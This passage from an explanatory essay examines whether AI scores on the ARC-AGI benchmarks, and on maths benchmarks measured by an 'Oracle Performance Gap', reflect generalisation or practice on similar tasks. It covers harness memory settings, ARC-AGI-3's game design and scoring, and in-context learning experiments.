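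Their evidence is a fragment of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think during an ARC Prize test. ARC's files store each grid as rows of digits. Programs that display the puzzles turn the digits into colours by a fixed code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code, yet the model wrote: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Matching ARC's ten colours to digits at random would get both right about once in 90 tries.

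This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC data and recognised the format from the digits alone. It is much weaker evidence about the model's score. The public tasks have been online since 2019, so a model could have learned which digit stands for which colour from ordinary web pages about ARC, even if its developer never made a practice puzzle. Knowing that 6 means magenta also doesn't help anyone find a puzzle's rule. And a developer who shuffled the colours in its practice puzzles, as ARC competitors often do, could train a model heavily on them without teaching it the colour code.

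Chollet and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional, or measure how much it helped. Their claim is plausible mainly because developers had the means and a reason to overfit. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* emphasises the reason, arguing that laboratories with a defined target and a million-dollar prize to win will optimise until they reach the target. It also notes that a system from the company Poetiq beat the human average on ARC-AGI-2 without training on those tasks. However, Poetiq's product is a harness, and the version that ARC Prize verified ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so it inherited whatever ARC training Google had given that model.

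### Was o3's preparation fair?

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The model scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to novel tasks. It also said that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks, and had shared no further details.

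People disputed whether that was fair preparation. In OpenAI's favour, Chollet and colleagues say the training tasks are there for test-takers to learn the format and the basic ideas that the hidden tasks assume. Each hidden task has its own rule, so practising on the public ones doesn't reveal the answers. Entrants in ARC Prize's own competitions also routinely train on far more.

On the other hand, ARC Prize presented the score as evidence that the model could adapt to novelty, though practising on 300 tasks makes the hidden ones less novel. ARC Prize also stresses that people can solve ARC tasks with no prior training. Unless GPT-4o had the same practice, the rise from its 5% to 75.7% reflects both a new kind of model and practice on ARC.

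OpenAI broke no rule, but it is still unclear what the score measured. Testing the same model without the ARC training would help answer this, but ARC Prize said it had not yet done so. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1, but OpenAI confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested, so its score can't replace the missing comparison. The preview's runs with six and 1,024 samples used the same training, so the larger run's extra 11.8 points came from more computation during the test rather than more practice.

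### NVARC's synthetic puzzles

NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, openly prepared with tasks resembling those in the hidden test. Its members, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of NVIDIA, scored 24.03% on the fully private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Their code repository, also called NVARC, lists 103,000 synthetic puzzles, which they expanded into 3.2 million altered versions and used to train a language model with four billion parameters, small by current standards.

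According to NVIDIA, methods that reason at length couldn't finish within the competition's limits on computing time, so the team did the complex reasoning earlier, when making the practice puzzles. The final models then "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns". Before answering each hidden puzzle, the system also trained briefly on that puzzle's examples, a technique called test-time training.

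Other competitors had worked similarly. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on the previous year's competition, lists a collection of 400,000 ARC-like tasks. It also describes Re-ARC, a set of programs that produce unlimited new examples of the 400 public training tasks.

NVARC's score is a fair record of how it performed on the private tasks, and nobody has suggested that it had access to any of them beforehand. But NVIDIA's announcement also presents ARC-AGI-2 scores as a proxy for how well a system can learn from almost nothing. That description doesn't fit NVARC, which had already trained on 3.2 million puzzle versions. A much better match is CompressARC, the tiny network from Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which trains only on the test puzzle and scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC scored 20 points higher, but the gap can't be attributed to prior training alone, because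 its model is also more than 50,000 times larger.

Because NVARC published its puzzles and methods, readers can use them to interpret its score. For o3 they have only one sentence about the training set, and for Gemini 3 only two colour names. NVARC's score of 24% on the private tasks also shows that training on similar puzzles has limits. The system failed the rest either because the synthetic puzzles didn't cover those kinds of task or because the model was too small to apply what it had learned.

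### How close the practice has to be

Two experiments varied the practice tasks and measured the effect on ARC-AGI-2. In *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) trained small networks of the same design from scratch, changing only the synthetic data. One set of data came from Re-ARC. For another, they had a coding model write programs similar to Re-ARC's for all 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, then checked the output with software, by eye and with a second model.

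| Synthetic data added to training | Accuracy on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| New examples of ARC-AGI-1 training tasks | 28.5% |
| New examples of ARC-AGI-2 training tasks | 37.2% |

Accuracy doubled, although none of the programs reproduced the evaluation tasks. By comparison, the paper's main subject, a new memory design, added only 3.2 points when the networks trained without synthetic data. The networks presumably learned elements that the training and evaluation tasks share. This is transfer, and a developer would also achieve it by covering the source of the test more densely.

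The experiment has some weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues ran the middle condition only once. The set for ARC-AGI-2 covers more tasks as well as closer ones, so quantity and resemblance changed together. The evaluation tasks are also public, though the networks never trained on their answers.

Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, come closer to separating the effect of the amount of training data from the effect of its resemblance to the test, and they tested on hidden tasks. They started from a released NVARC model, which averaged 28.96% on the 120 semi-private tasks over four runs. Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised the average to 31.72%. They also built 95,993 synthetic tasks from 12,000 rules and checked automatically that the rules behaved differently from one another. A model trained on the real tasks plus all the synthetic ones scored 28.61%,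 about the same as the starting model.

These synthetic puzzles only loosely resembled ARC tasks. Every input contained six colours and a key that assigned their roles, which changed from one example to the next. The output grid had the same shape as the input in 10.2% of examples, compared with 69.8% in the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks. No synthetic output was larger than its input. In the notation above, the extra tasks increased N without increasing c. Scores from repeated runs of the same system had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so a difference of three points is only suggestive.

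The same study also tested ARC-trained models on these unusual puzzles. Versions of a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 30% to 33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation inputs in single attempts. Given 30 of the synthetic puzzles, they solved three to five (10% to 17%). The lower score could mean that their skill was specific to ARC's style of puzzle, or the synthetic puzzles may be harder, since they are larger and Nguyen and Trinh did not check whether people can solve them.

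### The Oracle Performance Gap

Lookalike training doesn't need synthetic tasks when a benchmark comes with a public training set from the same source. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much a model gains from practising on the actual test questions instead of the official training questions. They call a model that trained on the test an oracle and define the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) as

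OPG = (oracle's test score − ordinary model's test score) / oracle's test score.

If the oracle scores 80% and the ordinary model 60%, the gap is 25% of the oracle's score. A gap near zero means the official training questions were as useful for training as the test itself.

They trained two versions of Qwen2.5, with three and seven billion parameters, on four benchmarks: MATH, GSM8K, a set of competition problems called DeepScaler, and HeadQA, which comes from Spanish medical exams. They used either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers. The table gives the results for the larger model.

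| Benchmark | Before training | After reinforcement learning on training questions | After reinforcement learning on test questions | OPG, reinforcement learning | OPG, supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% | 34.6% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.7% | 36.0% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.5% | 32.0% |

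Across both model sizes, the gap ranged from −0.77% to 1.07% for reinforcement learning and from 4.66% to 36.04% for supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning gap stayed below 2% when the researchers tried another algorithm, another model family and three more benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these test sets are largely redundant with their training sets, so doing well on unseen questions is no longer strong evidence of generalisation. They may be right, but a model that had learned mathematics perfectly from the training questions would also show a gap near zero, because seeing the test questions could not improve it. Neither a small gap nor the 70% score is enough on its own to distinguish real mastery from shallow practice on similar questions.

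The gap also depends on how the model is trained. Fine-tuning produced large gaps on the same benchmarks, so the test set alone can't explain a near-zero gap. A model may store little about particular questions during reinforcement learning. In the contamination experiments by Wang and colleagues, reinforcement learning on test questions helped hardly more than reinforcement learning on other questions. Chen's team found that training the seven-billion-parameter model on a tenth of the MATH training questions raised its score to 73.6%, almost as high as training on all of them. One would expect this if the training mostly made the model more reliable at things it could already do.

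The fine-tuning results are a poor standard of comparison because fine-tuning usually made the models worse. The larger model scored 68.8% on the MATH test questions before any extra training, but only 64.2% after fine-tuning on those same questions. On HeadQA, the fine-tuned oracles' scores match those of the models without extra training to two decimal places at both sizes. This looks like a copying error, and if the mistake is in the scores without extra training, the large HeadQA gain in the table is also unreliable.

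### Where the trained models failed

Chen and colleagues gave models trained by reinforcement learning three harder tests to find out what the good scores had not measured. The tests changed the difficulty of the problems, their distance from the training set, or the rules of mathematics.

For the difficulty test, they sorted MATH problems into five levels, trained a separate model on each, and tested the models on a balanced set of new problems. The three-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest level solved 32.5% of the hardest problems, while the one trained on the hardest level solved 47.5% of them and 95% of the easiest. They argue from this that skill carries over from hard problems to easy ones but not the other way. The results for their larger model barely support this. It solved 50.0% of the hardest problems when trained on the easiest level and 52.5% when trained on the hardest,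 a difference of one question if there were 40 questions per level, as the rounding of the scores suggests.

The distance test is more informative. The researchers used software that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that problems with similar wording and content get similar numbers. They picked 2,000 closely related problems from a pool of 44,785, trained a model on those, and sorted the remaining problems into five groups by their distance from the training set. The table shows how the model's accuracy changed after this training.

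| Distance from the training problems | Change, smaller model | Change, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Closest fifth | +2.25 points | +7.25 points |
| Second fifth | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third fifth | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth fifth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest fifth | −3.75 | −2.50 |

The benefit shrank at every step for both models, and training lowered scores on the farthest problems. Each group had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems and could be chance. The steady decline in benefit is more convincing than the final loss. It fits the idea that practice helps most on tasks close to those practised, with no sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar ones.

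For the last test, a language model rewrote MATH problems so that each stated a false rule and required the solver to follow it. One problem put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. Under that rule, 3 × 0 − 2 is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6, but the model gave the usual answer, −2. Accuracy fell from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller model and from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger one.

Chen and colleagues read this as definitive proof that the models recite what they know instead of reasoning. But an answer counted as correct only if the model had applied the false rule, which the larger model did in two cases out of five. They also report no results for the models before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the drop what that training did. The drop may come from an older habit learned from ordinary text, like answering base-nine sums in base ten. Some problems were faulty,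 but human reviewers judged about 95% of a sample of 50 to be solvable, so faults explain little of the drop.

### Past papers

A model that learns the general idea of a grid puzzle from synthetic examples and then solves hidden ones has generalised within that family of tasks. It is like a student who works through twenty years of past exam papers before sitting this year's exam. She is not cheating, because the questions are new to her, and if she answers 90% of them, she has learned to do that kind of problem. She will probably do well on next year's paper too.

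If a student scores 90% on an exam after practising on past papers, her mark is poor evidence of how quickly she would learn a subject she has never practised. A classmate who also got 90% but had never seen a past paper would be more likely to do well in an unfamiliar course. Similarly, training on tasks that resemble the hidden test doesn't invalidate a score, but it limits the claims the score can support. This matters more for ARC than for a mathematics benchmark, because ARC's designers presented it as a measure of how well a system handles tasks it was not prepared for.

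It is harder to tell where one family of tasks ends and another begins than the exam comparison suggests, because nobody has written a syllabus for ARC's hidden rules. In the distance test, training on one cluster of problems gave the larger model almost no advantage on the fourth-closest cluster, although the researchers describe the whole pool as mathematics. The model's score on nearby problems had really improved, but a claim that it had improved at "mathematical reasoning" in general would have been too broad.

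A developer can train a model on millions of puzzles resembling those in a hidden test without telling anyone, so testers may not know how much the model has practised. Testers can respond by building hidden tasks that differ from the public examples, as ARC Prize did for ARC-AGI-3, or by giving every model the same preparation before comparing them.

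## ARC-AGI-3, a hidden test built to differ from its public examples

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, partly because it believed that practice on similar tasks had spoiled its two sets of grid puzzles. This time it deliberately made the hidden tasks different from the public ones. ARC-AGI-3 does the most of any benchmark described so far to prevent such practice from determining the score.

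### Games without instructions

Each task is a small video game that changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell, though most games allow only some of these. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win.

In the public game cd82, for example, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to recreate a pattern shown in the top left corner. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had seen what both keys did by its sixth move, but never worked out the aim and scored 0%.

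The games require only Core Knowledge, as the earlier puzzles did. They contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". The designers don't publish the games' informal names, since a name could give away the goal. The first level of each game is easy enough that random play sometimes solves it, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

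There are 135 games in three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing people and developers what the format looks like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing companies' models through their interfaces |
| Fully private | 55 | Ranking entries in ARC Prize's competition |

ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. ARC Prize says in *ARC-AGI-3* that the private games use a wider range of mechanics and have limited overlap with the public ones, so that they are out-of-distribution relative to the public set. Secrecy still matters, because AI laboratories could train on the private games if they leaked, as Lukas Donkers, one of the game designers, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*.

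The designers also checked that the games differ from one another. They considered two games probably too similar if a single program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

This standard is lenient. Suppose two games each take a 300-line program, and the programs share 240 lines. A joint program would need those 240 lines plus 60 for each game, or 360 lines. That is 40% shorter than the two separate programs combined, so the pair passes even though four fifths of each solution is shared. The check also compares ARC Prize's games only with one another. ARC Prize requires each game to differ from existing video games too, but doesn't describe a similar measurement for that.

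Outsiders can't check how much the private games differ from the public ones, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which are harder. It describes the private games as significantly harder in its paper but treats the public games as harder in its testing policy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better, though one model's scores are weak evidence. Until ARC Prize resolves the contradiction, a gap between a model's public and hidden scores is hard to interpret.

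### How the scoring works

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If h is the number of actions that a typical successful person took on a level, and a is the number the AI system took, the level's score is

S = (h / a)², capped at 115%.

Internal reasoning doesn't count as an action. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, because level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on:

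game score = Σ (level number × S) / Σ (level number).

The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system completed. The total is the average over all games.

Take a game with five levels, whose weights add up to 15. An agent completes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions. Each of those levels scores (1/2)² = 25%, and together they have a weight of 6, so the game score is 6 × 25% / 15 = 10%. If the agent had matched the human count on the same three levels, it would have scored 40%. (ARC Prize uses five levels in its formula, but the public games have between six and ten.)

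Squaring the ratio penalises agents that try everything until something works. It also allows very different performances to produce the same total. A score of 25% could come from an agent that plays a quarter of the games as well as people do and gets nowhere in the rest, or from one that finishes every game but takes twice as many actions as people do. The difference matters for judging whether a system can cope with unfamiliar situations.

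When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two testers finished each one, not that a typical person finishes them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on those games.

The human standard has also become easier to meet. At launch, h was the action count of the second-best of ten players, and the cap was 100%. In April, ARC Prize changed h to the median action count among people who completed the level and raised the cap to 115%. It estimated the effect at about half a percentage point, but models scored almost nothing at the time. The change could matter much more for a stronger agent. If the second-best player took 10 actions on a level and the median player took 15, an agent that took 15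 would score 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

### Two kinds of overfitting

ARC Prize's paper distinguishes two kinds of preparation that would make a system's score misleading. Task-specific overfitting means building an agent with knowledge of the public games and then testing it on those games. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by training it on many generated games that resemble them or by giving it a harness with strategies for such games.

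Testing on private games addresses the first kind, and it is badly needed because a public score proves little. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made. Other developers came close without recordings. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, write out each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it, all without changing the models' weights. Opus 4.8 had scored about 1.5% on the semi-private games in the official test.

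ARC Prize has not verified the 99% score. The procedure also inflates it a little, because Zeng and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 first, used Fable 5 to rerun the games that scored below 80, and kept the better result. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a similar score on 25 games.

Domain-specific overfitting is harder to rule out, because a system prepared for this kind of game may also do well on the private games. ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to show developer-aware generalisation in Chollet's sense, and compares this to testing a person who does not know what the games will be. Because it runs the tests itself, it can exclude specialised harnesses, but it cannot inspect what a company trained its model on.

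### TR87 and BP35

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses when they could see only three public games. It then ran the harnesses on the whole public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University let the model run code to search through its past moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 rose from 0.0% to 97.1%, but its score on the game BP35 stayed at 0.0%.

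ARC Prize reasonably concludes that the model could read the grids and use the controls, since it reached 97.1% through the same interface. It also concludes that a harness's success on games its makers have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. The example supports this less well, because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers worked with. The harness therefore carried over to a new game, though not to every new game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* called TR87 a known environment, which doesn't match the paper's account.

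The games also differ in difficulty. Six of 12 people finished TR87, but only two of 14 finished BP35. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole contrast, because each of the ten best human players on BP35 completed at least six of its nine levels, while Opus 4.6 made no progress. The harness seems to have suited some games and not others, but two games are too few to tell how common each case is.

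ARC Prize's 2026 competition uses the fully private games. The entrant who placed third at the June milestone found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score (ARC Prize, 2026). One would expect this if the private games differ from the public ones, although noisy scores could have the same effect.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Scores on the semi-private games stayed near zero through the spring and then rose very quickly.

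| Model | Developer | Harness | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at release) | Anthropic | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Standard | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Anthropic | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

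When GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the result both scandalously bad and scandalously good, and predicted from the trend that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year. That happened by September, if one counts the higher of Astra's two scores, 99.9%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that score and describes the benchmark as saturated. Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects to crediting the model with it.

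### What each harness lets the model remember

The two harnesses differ mostly in what they keep between turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described in July how ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only the visible reply. On the next turn, GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

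The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold about 40 grids. Some levels take a person 50 moves, which means the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between turns. The other, called compaction, summarises older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

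ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* applied the same idea to the hidden games. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features. For Astra, these are compaction and preserved reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

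| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. The harness made a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. Oddly, Astra did better under the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps without private reasoning the model reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, but ARC Prize doesn't explain the result.

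There is a case for the fairness of each harness. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage under the Standard conditions, and only those conditions allow a direct comparison between companies. But OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so their scores on the Standard harness partly reflect how well they handle conditions unlike their training. The human testers could also remember their earlier reasoning.

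### How the reporting rules changed

At launch ARC Prize announced that official scores would use no harness. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools. Results with harnesses went on a separate community leaderboard, which ARC Prize warned people not to read as evidence of progress towards AGI. The official runs still needed software to decide what the model would see on its next turn, so "no harness" was not quite accurate, and that software turned out to affect scores a great deal.

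After OpenAI published its result, Chollet changed which test setups he would accept. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he accepted general settings that any customer can use and that the developer had not made for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that this could make comparisons between companies less even, but thought it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. Since September, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of result, labelling each.

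This departs from the launch policy but keeps its purpose. OpenAI uses preserved reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex, so turning them on doesn't give the model any strategies for puzzle games. The Provider Adapter harness therefore isn't what the paper calls domain-specific overfitting. But the change means that Astra's 99.9% can't fairly be compared with Opus 5's 30.2%.

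### Better memory, practice or learning?

Memory handling explains the difference between Astra's two scores, because the model and its training were the same in both tests. It explains much less of the rise in scores from one model to the next, so Constantin's headline is at most half right. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's July test and reached only 38.3%, though that test used the public games. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score under the same harness.

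Some of that eightfold rise may come from better memory, because Astra writes better notes. ARC Prize found them unusually precise and compact. In one game, Astra used a shorthand it had invented to record the level, the orientation of a rotating hub and the lengths of several moving parts in a single line. Notes like these make up for much of what the harness discards. But a player has to understand a game to write down its rules, so good notes are also evidence of learning.

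A second explanation is training on similar games. Developers have the format and 25 examples to work from, and the games automatically signal when a level is complete, which makes this easier because practice runs can be checked without human help. The private games differ from the public ones, but they may still resemble other games a developer trains on. Video games have an enormous variety of mechanics, so a developer with a broad enough collection could cover many of the private games' mechanics without knowing what they are.

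The replays from the spring suggest that the games were at first far from anything in the models' training data. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly mistook them for older games, including Tetris, Frogger and CoinRun, and wasted moves on rules that didn't carry over. Later models may have learned to explore more carefully, or they may have practised on games closer to these.

The best evidence on this question comes from tests of Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, which The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less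 familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data specific to the genre.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though they were much smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3. That difference is a good reason to think that part of the ARC-AGI-3 gain was specific to that benchmark, but the same improvement can also raise scores on two benchmarks by different amounts. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar mechanics is also based on only two games.

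There is no comparable evidence for Astra. By early October 2026, neither OpenAI nor Chollet appeared to have stated publicly whether Astra had trained on games of this kind. OpenAI's July post discusses harness settings but not training on puzzle games, and ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't discuss training data. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain either. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about language models, found the result impressive but complained that little is known about how the system works. He thinks the key question is how robust its models of the games are.

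ARC Prize favours the third explanation, better learning of unfamiliar games. Before the jump in scores, Chollet had said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In support of this explanation, Astra did well on 55 games that developers were not supposed to have seen, without being told the rules. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

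Using fewer actions than the human testers doesn't show that Astra learns faster than they do. Practice on similar games also reduces the number of actions needed, and the testers mostly had no such practice with ARC-AGI-3.

Memory features account for about the last third of Astra's best score. The rest probably reflects both practice and a better ability to work out rules, in proportions that nobody outside OpenAI can estimate. If the practice was broad enough to bring a model close to 100% on games designed to be unlike the public ones, it also produced a fairly general skill at games of this sort. ARC-AGI-3 can't test how far that skill extends to tasks that aren't small deterministic games on a grid.

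### After saturation

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model is AGI. It notes that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. For its next benchmarks, it is considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves and produce open-ended innovations. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a secondhand summary of an interview, reports that by March work on a fourth version had begun and ARC Prize planned a fifth, without a fixed timetable. No fourth version had appeared by early October.

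The competition on the fully private games continues, and its second milestone closed on 30 September. Entrants must publish their code to win prizes, so anyone can see which strategies come from the harness, though the models inside these entries come from companies with their own training data. The June winner ran a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which wrote and ran its own Python code as it played. The entry's makers reported that tools they had built by hand made it play worse.

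## In-context learning as evidence of generalisation

A model's weights stay fixed while it plays an ARC-AGI-3 game or solves an ARC grid puzzle, so it can only learn about the task from its prompt. This in-context learning is one of the best reasons to think that language models can generalise beyond their training tasks, because a model that can work out a new task from a few examples doesn't need to have been trained on it. But the examples may only help the model recognise a task it already knows. In that case, its success depends on what its training covered and is weak evidence that it can generalise further.

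### Recognising a task or learning it

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named these two possibilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the kinds of inputs and labels in the prompt, then applying what the model knew already. Task learning means picking up a new link between inputs and labels from the examples themselves. An invented prompt separates them:

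| Film review | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish | negative |
| I walked out after an hour | positive |
| The best thing I've seen all year | negative |
| Dull and far too long | ? |

A prompt can show film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, then ask for the label of a new negative review. A model that relies on recognition treats the task as sorting reviews by opinion and answers "negative", while a model that learns from the example pairs answers "positive". If the labels in the prompt were correct, both models would answer "negative", so an ordinary test with a few worked examples can't distinguish them.

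Pan and colleagues define pure recognition by a condition on the model's probabilities:

p(y | x, the example pairs) = p(y | x, the inputs, the labels).

On the right-hand side, the model has the inputs and the labels but no information about which label belongs to which input. If a model satisfies this condition, shuffling the labels among the examples doesn't change its answer.

The boundary between recognising a task and learning a new one is less sharp than the definition suggests. People often say the opposite of what they mean, and a model that has read a lot of sarcasm may recognise reversing opinions as a familiar task. Pan and colleagues accept that some of what they call learning could be an advanced kind of recognition. To tell which a model is doing on a given task, researchers need to know what was in its training data, so several groups have trained small models on data they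 generated themselves.

### How many rules a model must practise

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, only on linear regression. Each task is a hidden rule w, a list of eight numbers. The prompt gives up to 16 examples, each with a list x of eight random numbers and a result y = w·x plus noise. The model has to predict the result for the next x.

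The researchers limited the training to M different rules and varied M. They then tested the models on new rules, drawn at random in the same way as the training rules. For this problem they could calculate what a perfect recogniser and a perfect learner would do. The recogniser takes an average of the M rules it knows, weighted by how well each fits the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp[ −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² ],

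where σ² is the variance of the noise. The learner uses ridge regression, a standard method that can arrive at any rule:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X holds the example inputs, y their results, and I is the identity matrix.

A version with one number instead of eight shows the difference. Suppose σ² is 0.25 and the training contained only the rules y = x and y = 3x. The prompt gives y = 2.2 for x = 1 and y = 4.4 for x = 2, and the task is to predict y for x = 3. The recogniser puts almost all its weight on y = 3x, which fits better than y = x, and predicts 9.0. Ridge regression estimates a slope of about 2.1 and predicts 6.3, much closer to the true 6.6.

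With up to about 64 rules in training, the transformers behaved like the recogniser, doing as well as possible on those rules and badly on new ones. With more rules, they moved towards ridge regression. Training longer on the same set of rules made the models more like the recogniser if the number of rules was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like ridge regression if it was above. Above the threshold, longer training therefore improved their performance on new rules, even though the recogniser's method would have given a lower error on the training rules.

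This is good evidence that in-context learning can be more than a search through stored tasks. The threshold also grew slowly, from roughly 2¹⁴ rules with eight numbers per rule to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32, while the space of possible rules grows exponentially with the length of the list. But the new rules came from the same source as the training rules, so they were held-out tasks, like CoinRun's unseen levels, rather than out-of-distribution ones.

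Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the range of rules used in training. They treated each rule as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained each model only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. Then they tested it on all directions, including nearly opposite ones. When the angle was less than about 120°, the models did well only on directions inside or near the training range. When it was larger, they did about equally well on all directions. With noisy examples, the change came at about 135°.

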